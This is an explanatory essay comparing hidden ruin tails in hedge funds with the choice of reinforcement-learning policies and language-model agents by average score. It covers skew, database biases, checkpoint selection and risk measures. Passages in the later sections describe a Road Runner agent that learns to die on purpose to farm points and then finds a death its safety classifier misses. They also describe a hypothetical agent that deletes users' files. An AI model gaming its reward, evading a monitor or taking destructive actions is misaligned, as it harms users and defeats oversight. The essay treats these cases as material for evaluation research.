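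*The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) reports that Agarwal and Naik (2004) found put-like exposure in many strategies that trade shares. But Agarwal and Naik measured it using put options with strike prices only 1% below the market price. Jurek and Stafford object that this mostly captures the difference between rising and falling markets, which Lo had measured, and may miss exposure to crashes.

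Jurek and Stafford tested whether an investor could have copied hedge funds by selling puts. Each month from January 1996 to December 2010, their simulated investor sold a put on the S&P 500, kept cash as security and bought the put back a month later. On January 31, 1996, for example, the index stood at 636. The investor sold a put that would pay if the index ended below 610, received $2.38 for it and set aside $302 of capital. The investor bought it back on February 29 for $1.88 and, including interest, earned 0.6% for the month.

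They tried four versions, using puts with strike prices that averaged between 4% and 13% below the market. In each, they adjusted the leverage (the largest possible payout divided by the capital behind it) until the average return equaled the before-fee average return of a broad hedge fund index.

The averages therefore matched by design, but the gains and losses could have come at different times. Instead, the hedge funds and the put sellers both lost heavily in August 1998 and the autumn of 2008, made little after the internet bubble burst, and did well in booms.

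Jurek and Stafford also ran a test in which the averages could differ. They set the leverage using data up to June 2003 and then compared returns over the next seven and a half years. The average return from selling puts differed significantly from that of only one of twelve indices of hedge funds with mainly share-related strategies, and in that case the puts earned more. Portfolios built with standard models, which assume that a fund moves in proportion to the market and a few other factors, earned 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points a year less than the hedge funds.

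Selling puts explained only about half of the quarterly variation in the broad index, while the standard models explained 68% to 82%, and adding the puts to those models didn't improve them. Put selling also fitted some strategies badly, such as managed futures, in which managers trade futures contracts and often follow trends. A fund can also behave like a put seller without meaning to sell insurance. Hedge funds borrow, and lenders and investors tend to withdraw money after losses, which can turn a moderate loss into a severe one.

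The typical hedge fund also seems to have been much safer than Lo's fund, Capital Decimation Partners. The version that sold puts about 7% below the market had leverage of 2, so it would have lost all its capital only if the market had fallen about 54% before the options expired. Jurek and Stafford estimate that Capital Decimation Partners had leverage of about 7.

Their four versions also show why a good record can mislead. All earned the same average return. The version that sold puts furthest below the market price, with the most leverage, had the lowest volatility, the smallest worst loss and the weakest link to the market, so it was the safest by the usual measures. But a market fall of about 37% would have wiped it out, while the version that sold the closest puts could have survived a fall of almost 60%. In a 2011 draft of the paper, Jurek and Stafford predicted that investors who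 rely on traditional measures would be drawn to highly leveraged investments in safe-looking assets.

### How many styles of fund have negative skew?

Malliaris and Yan measured skew directly in ten hedge fund indices, each covering one investing style, from 1994 to April 2008. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Style | Share of assets | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-income arbitrage | 4.7% | −3.35* |
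| Event-driven | 24.4% | −3.27* |
| Convertible arbitrage | 1.9% | −1.59* |
| Multi-strategy | 10.4% | −1.06* |
| Emerging markets | 8.5% | −0.79 |
| Managed futures | 4.0% | 0.02 |
| Global macro | 13.8% | 0.05 |
| Long/short equity | 26.4% | 0.19 |
| Equity market neutral | 5.3% | 0.34 |
| Dedicated short bias | 0.6% | 0.83* |

Funds in the four styles with significantly negative skew held 41% of the assets. Funds that bet on falling share prices, the only style with significantly positive skew, held less than 1%. Malliaris and Yan find the negative skew of multi-strategy funds especially informative, because the managers of these funds aren't tied to one strategy.

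But five styles, with 58% of the assets, had no significant skew. They include the largest style, long/short equity, in which managers buy some shares and bet against others. More than half of the assets with negative skew belonged to event-driven funds, which bet on mergers, bankruptcies and similar events. The skew estimate for that style is also the least certain of the ten, so a few extreme months may account for much of it. Because the data end before the worst of the 2008 crisis, some of the other styles may look better than they were.

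An index can also hide the failures of individual funds because, as Malliaris and Yan point out, independent losses largely cancel out in an average. A fund that gains 1% a month but has a 1% chance of losing everything has a skewness of about −10. Their data covered about 900 funds, or 90 per style on average. An index of 90 equal-sized funds of this kind would have a skewness of only about −1 if the funds failed independently, and ordinary market movements would bring it closer to zero. An index with no significant skew could still contain some funds with hidden ruin tails.

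When an index does have strong negative skew, many of its funds have probably lost money at the same time. Lo shows that this danger is hard to see in advance. In his model, two funds share only a shock that hits every fund in one period out of a thousand. If the shock's variance is ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the two funds is about 0.9 when the shock arrives but less than 0.01 overall. An investor who bought both funds to spread the risk would not see the danger in the usual statistics.

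### How databases lose the failures

Hedge funds report to commercial databases voluntarily, which makes the industry look better than it is. Many databases drop failed funds, which causes *survivorship bias*. A fund may also join only after a few good years, which the database then adds to its history. Funds that start badly tend not to join, so this *backfill bias* raises the average return. A failing fund often stops reporting before its last and worst months, which researchers call *delisting bias* or *liquidation bias*.

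Survivorship bias can make riskier funds appear to earn more. Suppose 100 funds have a true mean return of zero and a volatility of 10% a year, and a database deletes any fund that falls 20% below its starting value. If returns add up without compounding, about 37 funds disappear within five years. Those funds lost 20% each, and the average across all 100 is still zero, so the 63 survivors must have gained an average of about 12%, or 2.4% a year. If the volatility is 20%, about 65 funds disappear and the survivors gain an average of 7.6% a year. Someone studying only the survivors would conclude that the more volatile funds earn much more, although both groups have a true mean return of zero.

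Estimates of these biases vary widely. Jurek and Stafford cite Malkiel and Saha (2005), who found that adding defunct funds lowered the average return by 4.42 percentage points a year between 1996 and 2003. The gap between backfilled and other returns was 7.34 points. CXO Advisory summarizes a study of 8,935 funds from 2002 to 2010, in which survivorship bias was about 2.8 points a year for single funds and backfill bias was only 0.7. Liquidation bias was about 2.3 points across all funds and was roughly three times higher during and after the financial crisis than before.

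In *Hedge Fund Performance*, Joenväärä, Kauppila and colleagues (2019) merged seven databases covering 1994 to 2016. Average returns in the individual databases were 0.58 to 1.25 percentage points a year higher than in the merged one, even after the researchers removed backfilled data. Funds that reported to more databases also had higher average returns, presumably because successful managers advertise more widely. In another paper called *Hedge Fund Performance*, Yang, Havranek and colleagues (2024) collected 1,019 estimates of hedge funds' risk-adjusted returns from 74 studies. Studies that corrected for problems such as backfill and survivorship reported lower returns.

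Missing final months matter most for hidden ruin tails, because a database can keep every dead fund and still lack the month it failed. Suppose a fund gains 1% a month with a 1% monthly chance of losing everything. Without the final month, its record never shows a loss, and its average return is about 12 points a year above the true mean. If one fund in ten were like this, the missing months would raise the recorded average return of all funds by about 1.2 points a year. The estimated liquidation bias of 2.3 points is large enough to include many such failures, but a larger number of moderate final losses would produce the same figure.

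The indices that Malliaris and Yan used exclude backfilled returns and contain little survivorship bias. If some funds still stopped reporting before their final losses, the true skew was probably more negative than the table shows.

### Could the skew be a fair price for risk?

Negative skew in hedge funds would be much less worrying if investors knowingly accepted it in exchange for adequate returns. In *Risk Premia*, Lempérière and colleagues find that investors earn a premium for bearing negative skew even where no manager has a record to protect. Stocks beat government bonds in 26 of 27 countries, by about 5 percentage points a year on average. More volatile markets didn't have higher returns, but markets with more negative skew tended to. The correlation was about 0.4, which they call encouraging but not particularly convincing.

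Stronger evidence comes from comparing companies by size. By the paper's own measure, the smallest American companies have had a skewness of −1.83 since 1950 and the largest −0.39. The researchers also built portfolios in ten countries that bought small companies and bet against large ones. All ten had negative skew, and all but Australia's made money. Investors in these markets can look up past crashes, so the extra return is hard to attribute to hidden losses.

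Survivorship may still inflate the country figures. For example, the series for Hungary and Poland begin in 1999, so they leave out what happened to investors when both countries lost their prewar stock exchanges. Like trend following, American shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value are an exception to the finding. They have earned higher returns without having more negative skew.

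Jurek and Stafford's results suggest that hedge fund returns were roughly fair compensation for risk before fees and left investors little or nothing extra after fees. After fees, the funds earned more than 6% a year above the risk-free rate. Under a standard model, investors would have required only about 3%, so the managers seemed highly skilled. But Jurek and Stafford calculated that an investor with 35% to 50% of a portfolio in hedge funds should demand 6.9% to 8.7% for bearing losses like those from selling put options. The funds fell short of that by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points a year, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Selling puts directly would have earned about 3.5 to 4 points more than the funds did, mainly because it avoided their fees.

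Joenväärä and colleagues reach a similar result with different methods. After adjusting for risk, they find that the average fund earned an extra 3.1% to 4.5% a year before fees, but no measurable extra return after fees. If these estimates are right, the funds did earn a return for tail risk or the managers' skill, but it went to the managers as fees.

Some strategies that look like tail bets may not be. Fixed-income arbitrage, which tries to profit from small differences in the prices of related bonds, has a reputation for making small, steady gains at the risk of a rare large loss. Malliaris and Yan report that Duarte, Longstaff and Yu (2007) show some of these strategies can produce positive skew. Yet the index of real fixed-income arbitrage funds had the most negative skew of all ten styles. Managers may have preferred the versions with rare large losses, as the fee and career models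 predict, or borrowing may have made ordinary losses much worse in a crisis.

### What happens after investors choose past winners?

A risk premium and selection can operate together, since a premium is one reason hidden risk earns money in ordinary periods. The important question is whether people who choose past winners take on more tail risk than they are paid for.

To find out, researchers could rank funds using only the returns known at the time, then compare the top funds with others of the same style over the following years. They would have to include every closed fund at its final value. Under either explanation, a larger share of the past winners than of the other funds should eventually collapse. If the winners' returns fairly compensated investors for that risk, the winners should still earn at least as much as the other funds on average, with the collapses included. They should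 earn less if selection had favored funds whose returns were too low for their risk of ruin.

The effect was large in the invented pool of 100 funds but would be harder to detect in real data, because a crisis hits many funds at once. The fifteen years that Jurek and Stafford studied contain only two severe shocks to hedge funds, in 1998 and 2008, so even thousands of fund records provide little independent evidence about such events.

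Malliaris and Yan describe how investors moved money into and out of convertible arbitrage funds, which trade bonds that their owners can exchange for shares. The funds' returns had a skewness of −1.59. By the end of 2004 the funds were very popular and managed about $40 billion. After large losses in 2005, their assets fell by half within months. The strategy then seemed more profitable than before, but money was slow to return, even in 2006. Investors had crowded in before the losses and left after them, as people who choose by recent results would, but this doesn't prove that the funds' earlier records had attracted them.

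Two studies come closer to the test because they follow funds after ranking them, but both measure average returns and don't single out rare, large losses. Joenväärä and colleagues divided funds into five groups by past performance and found that the top group later earned better risk-adjusted returns than the bottom one. This is evidence against the idea that most past winners are about to collapse. But the advantage almost vanished when the researchers gave larger funds more weight, so it existed mainly among small funds that hold little of the industry's money. Missing final returns could also have made the past winners look better than they were.

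Alpha Architect reports a less encouraging result from Joel Handy and Lorent Meksi (2025), who studied managed-futures funds. Each year from 2000 to 2021, they picked the top one, three or five managers by return relative to risk over the previous three years and tracked their performance over the next year. The chosen managers trailed an index of the whole group, and picking only the top manager gave the worst result. Many managed-futures funds follow trends, and the style showed almost no skew in Malliaris and Yan's data, so the optimizer's curse is a more likely cause of the shortfall than hidden ruin tails. A similar study of event-driven or fixed-income arbitrage funds that included their final losses would be a much better test.

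## Does choosing a trained policy by its average score carry the same danger?

Choosing a trained policy by its average test score can go wrong in the same way as choosing a fund by its past returns. A walking robot that falls once in a thousand runs will usually get through twenty test runs without falling. Experiments clearly show that policies with similar average scores can differ widely in how easily they fail. There is much less evidence that choosing by average score favors the dangerous policies, because that also requires the risky behavior to raise scores in ordinary runs.

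### How developers choose a policy

Training changes a policy through many small updates to its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to each situation. A policy that walks well can get worse after further updates and recover later, so the last version isn't always the best. Results also vary between random seeds, so developers often train with several seeds, save checkpoints at regular intervals, run each checkpoint through a few test episodes (complete runs of the task), and keep the one with the highest average score.

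Software libraries make part of this choice by default. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) identifies three rules in standard libraries. The simplest keeps the last policy. Another keeps the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, some of which come from earlier versions of the policy. A third periodically runs separate test episodes and keeps the policy with the best average on them. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, this kind of testing is optional and uses five episodes per check by default.

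The researchers compared the rules on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making two-legged and four-legged bodies walk. They trained policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, using 30 seeds per task. They estimated how good each policy really was by averaging its scores from 500 starting states. They scored each rule's chosen policy on a scale from 0, for the worst policy of that training run so far, to 1, for the best. They held the test-episode rule to a slightly higher standard, the best policy that training could have reached if the time spent on testing had also gone to training.

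Each training run had an early, a middle and a late phase, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. The median result was above 0.75 in all 21 with the test-episode rule, and in 20 with each of the other two rules. The exception was early training of the four-legged "ant", where those two rules each had a median below 0.25.

Choosing a policy using separate test episodes gave a better one than either alternative rule in about two-thirds of comparisons. It helped most when performance had dropped. The test-episode rule beat the last-policy rule in 66% of untied comparisons when the latest policy was still close to the best so far, and in every comparison when the latest policy had lost most or all of the best one's lead over the run's average.

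The usual rules work fairly well by this standard, and a few test episodes improve them. But the standard is an average over 500 episodes, so it mostly measures how well a rule picks the policy with the highest average.

### What the test episodes leave out

If a policy completes 500 episodes without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes has a 61% chance of completing all 500 without a failure. If one of the 500 episodes does fail and scores zero, the average drops by only 0.2%, which could easily be less than the difference between two good checkpoints.

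Five episodes are good enough for ranking policies by average score, but they can easily miss occasional failures. When Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked policies by five episodes and again by 500, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the task (1 would mean an identical order). Yet a policy that fails in 10% of its episodes has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a five-episode test.

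A limited budget also encourages short tests. The researchers tried between five and 500 episodes per check while capping the total amount of testing, and five gave the best overall accuracy. Longer tests meant checking fewer checkpoints, which made it easier to miss a good one. Testing many policies briefly is therefore better than testing a few thoroughly when the goal is to find the highest average, but it is the wrong approach for finding a rare failure.

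As with funds, testing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will have a clean record by luck. If a hundred policies each fail in half of their episodes and the tests are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one passes five in a row. A clean five-episode record from the best of hundreds of checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the policy is reliable.

The optimizer's curse applies here too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes studies that reported the highest score reached during training, or across several runs, instead of the score at the end. CURL, an algorithm for Atari games, had seemed better than the older DER partly because its developers reported a maximum of this kind. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those reported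 for CURL. Testing the chosen policy on new episodes would correct most of this error, but a small number of episodes could still miss a rare failure.

### How danger can change while the score stays high

A policy's danger can change during training even after it has mastered its task. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues studied this in *Trial without Error* (2017) using the Atari game Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They treated moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A person watched for about four hours and blocked every such move. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over and penalized the learning system for each attempt.

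The system learned to play well and mostly stayed away from the zone, but its attempts to enter never stopped completely. The researchers suspected that the cause was either randomness in its choice of actions or the continued training, so they switched each off in turn. The table gives the number of attempted catastrophes per 100 games.

| How the policy picks actions | Training continues | Training stopped |
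|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its probabilities | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while training continued, but stopping the training did. Saunders and colleagues blame *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. Once a policy avoids the zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and later updates can erase what it learned from the penalty, so that it has to enter the zone again to relearn. In a separate comparison without blocking, the catastrophes continued even though the penalty was larger than anything the system could win in a game.

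After the system had mastered Pong, the probability its policy assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. Checkpoints saved at different points in this run could therefore play equally well but differ enormously in danger. The most dangerous ones would be fairly easy to catch. If the critical situation came up once per game, a policy with a probability of 0.3 would have a 17% chance of getting through five games without a catastrophe and almost no chance of getting through twenty. A checkpoint with a probability of 0.01 would be harder to catch, because it would have an 82% chance of getting through twenty games.

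Even those figures apply only if the tester counts entries into the zone. Ordinary Pong has no such zone, so the game score alone would never reveal the problem, however many games the policy played. The experiment is evidence that a tester can learn little about this kind of danger from a good score, but it doesn't show that the dangerous moments had higher scores.

### Similar scores with different tails

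Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, compared many more policies. They trained the simulated ant with three standard algorithms, using 20 seeds for each and saving ten checkpoints per seed, for a total of 600 policies. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave each copy one more training update based on different data, and recorded how well it walked.

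Policies with similar average scores had very different spreads. Some stayed close to their usual score after almost every update, while others lost at least half of it after up to about 10% of updates. The simulator and the trained policies were deterministic, so the differences came entirely from small changes in the weights.

The researchers then examined how failures happened in several simulated bodies by tracking the rewards of a successful copy and a failing one from the same original policy. The two usually earned rewards at almost the same rate until the failing copy made a sudden misstep, so the earlier results gave little warning, as with a fund that sells insurance. In one two-legged task, the failing copy fell and the episode ended. In another task, the body got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, though it sometimes recovered.

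Developers normally stop updating a policy when they put it to use, so these figures aren't failure rates for a finished policy. A policy that fails after 10% of updates might never fail if its weights stay fixed. Rahn and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the more stable policies may also cope better with other disturbances, including the move from a simulator to a real robot, but this experiment doesn't test that.

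The training method also affects how much disturbance a policy can take. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) started with checkpoints that had already solved their tasks and randomly changed their weights until the altered copies typically failed. Checkpoints trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random variations of it, withstood changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on how failure was defined. A developer who only checked whether each checkpoint solved its task would have missed this difference.

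### Averages that dilute or discard failures

Some teams choose between checkpoints of a robot policy without running the robot, because real trials are slow and can cause damage. They compare each checkpoint's predicted movements with those in recorded demonstrations and average the errors. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) tested this method on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. It checked the rankings against how often each checkpoint completed its task in 200 attempts.

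Ranking by average squared error was no better than random. Its correlation with the true ranking was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.20, and it never put the most successful checkpoint first. Ranking by the loss used to train the policies did better, with a correlation of 0.52.

An average over time can hide one decisive mistake. Kim and colleagues took a single policy for putting a lid on a box and disturbed its movements in two ways, with small errors throughout or with larger errors only while the robot was lining up the lid. Average squared error changed by almost exactly the same amount in both versions, about 2.5%, but the success rate fell by 4 percentage points in the first and by 40 in the second.

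Their own score gives more weight to such mistakes. It rates each step from 0 to 1, with full marks for any movement within the range seen in successful demonstrations. It then multiplies the ratings together as the task goes on and averages the running product. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a policy gets full marks on every step except the 20th, where it gets 0.1. The plain average is 0.991, but the running product is 0.1 from the 20th step on, so the score is 0.271. This score had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking.

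The study concerns errors in predicted movements, not rewards, and compares methods by their average success rate, so it is evidence about failures common enough to affect that rate. Finding rarer failures on real robots would take many more trials. Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 real trials, but only 30 per checkpoint on each task, and a checkpoint that succeeded in all 30 could still fail almost 10% of the time.

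Researchers who compare training algorithms sometimes deliberately leave out the failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest 25% and the highest 25% of runs and averages the rest. This helps because most studies can do only three to ten runs per task, and one freak result can dominate an ordinary average. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to such results and needs fewer runs than the median to give a precise estimate.

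The interquartile mean also discards the worst quarter of runs, which someone worried about ruin would want to see. Suppose one algorithm scores 100 on 15 of 20 seeds and zero on the other five, while a second scores 95 on all 20. Their ordinary means are 75 and 95, but their interquartile means are 100 and 95, so the algorithm that fails a quarter of the time ranks first.

This is acceptable when people use the interquartile mean for its intended purpose, comparing algorithms by their typical performance. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above every possible score, which would show the five collapses immediately. The danger comes from using the interquartile mean alone to decide what to deploy. The interquartile mean also describes differences between training runs, so even a perfect score on every seed doesn't show how often any one of the resulting policies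 fails.

The measure is still in use. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports it for both final results and training curves. For the curves, it drops the top and bottom quarters separately at each moment. If runs collapsed briefly at different times, with no more than a quarter down at once, the curve could look smooth even though every run had collapsed at some point.

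### When the dangerous policy scores higher

As with the ruinous funds, choosing by average score favors dangerous policies only if they score higher in ordinary episodes. A textbook exercise called *cliff walking* shows how this can happen. In the version in Drake University's course material, a simulated walker crosses a grid from a start square to a goal and loses one point with each step. A cliff lies between the start and the goal. If the walker steps off it, it loses 100 points and returns to the start.

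The grid in *Numerical Computing with Python* has four rows and twelve columns. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, for a score of −13. The safest route runs along the top row and takes 17 steps, for a score of −17. The edge route scores four points more whenever the walker doesn't fall. Ignoring the steps repeated after a fall, its average score is −13 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of a fall per episode, so the safe route has the higher average when *p* is above 4%.

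The original exercise has no hidden tail. During training, the walker takes a random step 10% of the time to explore. On the edge route, these steps make it fall on about 24% of attempts, which is too often to miss. Sarsa, one of the two algorithms in the exercise, accounts for the random steps and learns a longer, safer route. The other, Q-learning, learns the edge route, which is best for a walker that never takes a random step. If the developer switches off exploration after training, the walker on the edge route never falls.

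A hidden tail appears if the trained walker is slightly unreliable, perhaps because the ground is sometimes slippery. Suppose it falls in 5% of episodes on the edge route. That route then averages −18, which is worse than the safe route's −17, but a test of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of containing no falls. If there are none, the edge route averages −13 in the test and is selected.

The table gives the chance that a test ranks the edge route above the safe one. In the last column, the fall is ten times rarer and its penalty ten times larger, so the true mean stays at −18.

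| Test episodes | 5% chance of losing 100 | 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 26% | 61% |
| 500 | 13% | 29% |

Having several candidates makes the error more likely. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints that take the edge route and one that takes the safe route, with 20 episodes each. If the edge route carries a 5% chance of a fall per episode, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten never falls during testing. The developer will then almost certainly choose a checkpoint that takes the edge route.

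This result depends on the extra four points. A walker that took a risk without saving any steps, like the driver with bad eyesight, could at best match the safe route's score.

A training reward can also favor dangerous policies by penalizing disasters too lightly. Some algorithms clip every reward to between −1 and +1 because this makes learning more stable. In the game Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues found that clipping prevented them from making the penalty for a catastrophe larger than the points available in the rest of the game. In cliff walking with clipped rewards, the walker would lose only one point for a fall, plus the points for the steps it had to repeat. The edge route would then have the better average unless the walker fell on roughly a third of its attempts or more. The unclipped score would still show the loss, but training would already have taught the walker to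 go along the edge.

### Does this happen with trained policies?

Rahn and colleagues found one case that resembles the cliff. They compared two policies for a simulated one-legged hopper that had similar average scores. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, and its scores after one more update had a thick lower tail. The other stayed upright and could be slower, but almost always kept going. They report similar examples for other simulated bodies. If faster gaits are regularly less stable, a short test without a fall will tend to favor the unstable gait.

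Road Runner, another Atari game in Saunders and colleagues' study, is a clearer case of a score that rewards failure. The player is supposed to escape a coyote, and the researchers treated any death on the first level as a catastrophe. But dying at the right moment let the player repeat part of that level, where points were easier to earn than on the next one, so the system learned to die on purpose. After the researchers trained a classifier to block the deaths, the system eventually found another way to die, in a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't recognize the danger. These deaths were frequent and easy to see, so they weren't a hidden tail, but they do show that training will find a harmful strategy if that strategy raises the score.

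Other results suggest that training could often, in principle, move to a more stable policy without lowering the score. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of policies for ant, hopper and other tasks that had similar scores but different tails, and gradually blended the weights of one into the other. When both policies came from the same training run, the score rarely collapsed along the way, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them.

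*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) changed PPO training to penalize situations in which the predicted scores had unusually heavy tails. For a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation of scores after one more update fell from 799 to 196, while the average score stayed about the same. For a simulated half-cheetah, the standard deviation rose from 265 to 413. The method therefore does not reduce instability in every case, but the walker result shows that a policy can be much more stable and still score about as well.

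When a safer policy can score as well as a riskier one, choosing by average score is like picking between them at random. There is strong evidence that average scores can fail to separate safer trained policies from riskier ones, but little evidence that choosing by average favors the riskier ones. The hopper is the best example here of such favoring, and even there the tail comes from further updates to the policy, not from repeated runs of a finished one.

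A direct test, like the one for funds, would rank finished policies on a few episodes and then count their failures over thousands more. This would take decades with funds, but simulated policies need only computing time. Rahn and colleagues already ran 600,000 episodes to measure the tails of their 600 policies. The result would probably vary by task. Selection is most likely to favor policies with hidden failures where speed adds a lot to the score and keeping a safety margin takes time, as in the example of the tailgating driver.

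### Agents built on language models

Developers of language models choose checkpoints in similar ways. Echevarrieta and colleagues say the usual practice is to keep either the last model or the one that did best in periodic tests, and they cite the 2022 paper by Ouyang and others on training language models to follow instructions as an example. Many of these models now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A common benchmark score for an agent is the share of tasks it completes, which is an average of ones and zeros.

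An average score can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their attempts. One always succeeds at the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. The other has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A tester can tell them apart by running each task several times and counting only the tasks that the agent completes on every attempt. With eight attempts per task, the first agent still scores 90%, but the second scores about 43%. The difference matters to someone who relies on an agent every day, because the first agent's failures are predictable.

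Repeated-success measures don't distinguish a harmless failure from a disaster, though. A cautious agent might complete 90% of its attempts and otherwise stop and ask for help. A bolder agent might complete 95%, but delete files that its user can't recover in one attempt out of a thousand. The bolder agent has the better average and the better repeated-success score over eight attempts, 66% against 43%.

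More testing won't correct this ranking, because the bolder agent's true mean is higher too. In the cliff example, a fall carries a far larger penalty than an ordinary step, so a long enough test shows that the edge route is worse. A pass-or-fail benchmark instead gives a deleted archive the same zero as a misspelled name, so the tester has to count destructive actions separately or give them a much lower score.

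Once the tester counts destructive actions, the test also has to be long enough to catch rare ones. A benchmark of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of missing an action that happens once in a thousand. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a destructive action, under conditions that resemble the agent's real work. At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day would still cause about ten such losses daily. Further training can also bring back a behavior that an earlier version had lost, as it did in Pong, so a test that finds no destructive actions in one checkpoint doesn't guarantee the same for the next.

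## Can a tail-sensitive score choose better than the average?

Someone who worries about ruin can rank strategies by their bad outcomes instead of their average. Most of the several standard scores that do this would reject a strategy with a hidden ruin tail if every possible outcome and its probability were known. But people have to calculate these scores from a track record, and if the record is short and the ruin hasn't happened yet, a tail-sensitive score can favor the dangerous strategy even more strongly than the average does.

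### Six scores

The table defines each score so that higher is better. *x* is the return in one period, *m* the average return, *s* the standard deviation, *n* the number of periods, *f* the return on a safe asset, and Δ*t* the length of a period in years.

| Score | Definition | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | (*m* − *f*)/*s* | The safe asset |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The return at the edge of the worst share *α* of outcomes | *α*, often 5% or 1% |
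| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average return within the worst share *α* | *α* |
| Worst of *k* | min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) | *k* |
| Lower confidence bound | *m* − *z* × *s*/√*n* | *z*, which is 1.645 for 95% confidence |
| Manipulation-proof measure | ln{average of [(1 + *x*)/(1 + *f*)]^(1 − *ρ*)} / [(1 − *ρ*)Δ*t*] | *ρ*, the aversion to risk, usually 2 to 4 |

Many papers state VaR and CVaR as losses, so a higher figure is worse. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) points out that CVaR includes the ordinary average as a special case, where the "worst" 100% of outcomes are averaged.

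The next table compares two funds from the earlier pool of 100. The ruinous fund gains 1% a month but has a 1% monthly chance of losing everything. The honest fund's monthly returns follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%. The safe asset earns nothing, and *ρ* is 3. The true scores use the full range of outcomes, and the last column uses 36 months without ruin.

| Score | Honest fund, true | Ruinous fund, true | Ruinous fund, clean record |
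|---|---|---|---|
| Average, monthly | 0.5% | −0.01% | 1% |
| Sharpe ratio, monthly | 0.25 | −0.001 | Unbounded |
| 5% VaR | −2.8% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% CVaR | −3.6% | −19.2% | 1% |
| Worst of 36 months, on average | −3.7% | −29.7% | 1% |
| Lower confidence bound, 36 months | −0.05% | −2.8% | 1% |
| Manipulation-proof measure, yearly | 5.3% | Minus infinity | 11.9% |

The true CVaR clearly ranks the honest fund above the ruinous one. The ruinous fund's worst 5% of outcomes consist of a 1% chance of losing everything and a 4% chance of an ordinary month, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −100% + 0.04 × 1%)/0.05, or −19.2%. Every other true score except VaR also ranks the honest fund higher.

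If the ruinous fund's loss has not yet occurred, all seven scores rank it above the honest fund. The honest fund's scores over 36 months are usually close to its true ones, while the ruinous fund's average, VaR, CVaR and worst month are all 1%. Its standard deviation is zero, so its Sharpe ratio has no upper limit. The loss appears in only 30% of 36-month records, and by then the fund has closed, so no score is needed to reject it.

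Switching from the average to CVaR makes the choice slightly worse here. An investor who picks the fund with the higher 36-month average will choose the ruinous one 65% of the time. An investor who picks the fund with the better sample CVaR will choose it 70% of the time, which is every time it survives. The first figure is lower because an honest fund's average occasionally exceeds 1% by luck.

The difference is much larger in the full pool. After 36 months, the fund with the best average was ruinous only 0.2% of the time, because some honest fund nearly always did better. If the investor ranked the same 100 funds by Sharpe ratio, sample CVaR or worst month, the surviving ruinous funds would take about the first seven places, because they have had no bad months by then and every honest fund has had some.

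As before, this is partly because the ruinous funds' returns are unnaturally steady. If their ordinary months varied as much as an honest fund's, they wouldn't fill the top places so reliably, but a ruinous fund with no ruinous loss on record would still beat any one honest fund more often than not.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* suggests that CVaR is better used to score the rule for choosing than to score each candidate on its record. The score then accounts for luck in both the record and what happens next. For these two funds, the next month's 5% CVaR is −15.4% for an investor who chooses by average, −16.2% for one who chooses by sample CVaR, and −3.6% for one who always takes the honest fund. This calculation identifies a bad rule before any loss has occurred, but only because we assumed a 1% chance of ruin.

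### How VaR rewards moving losses past the cutoff

VaR misses the risk of ruin even when the chooser knows every probability. The ruinous fund's 5% VaR is +1%, because its loss has a 1% probability and so lies entirely beyond the 5% cutoff.

A manager can take advantage of this. Suppose a strategy has a 6% chance each month of losing 10% and otherwise gains 1%, so its 5% VaR is −10%. The manager then changes the strategy so that it has a 4% chance of losing 15%. The expected loss from bad months is still 0.6%, but the 5% VaR rises to +1%, so a bank or fund that limits its traders by VaR would see no risk.

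CVaR reflects this change, falling from −10% to −11.8%, but it gives no extra weight to ruin. If the manager concentrates the same expected loss further, into a 0.6% chance of losing everything, the 5% CVaR is −11.1%, slightly better than −11.8%. CVaR averages the bad outcomes, so a rare fatal loss can count the same as more frequent survivable ones, as in an ordinary average. Someone for whom ruin is final would need a smaller *α*, or a score that weights large losses more than in proportion to their size.

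### How to get a high Sharpe ratio without skill

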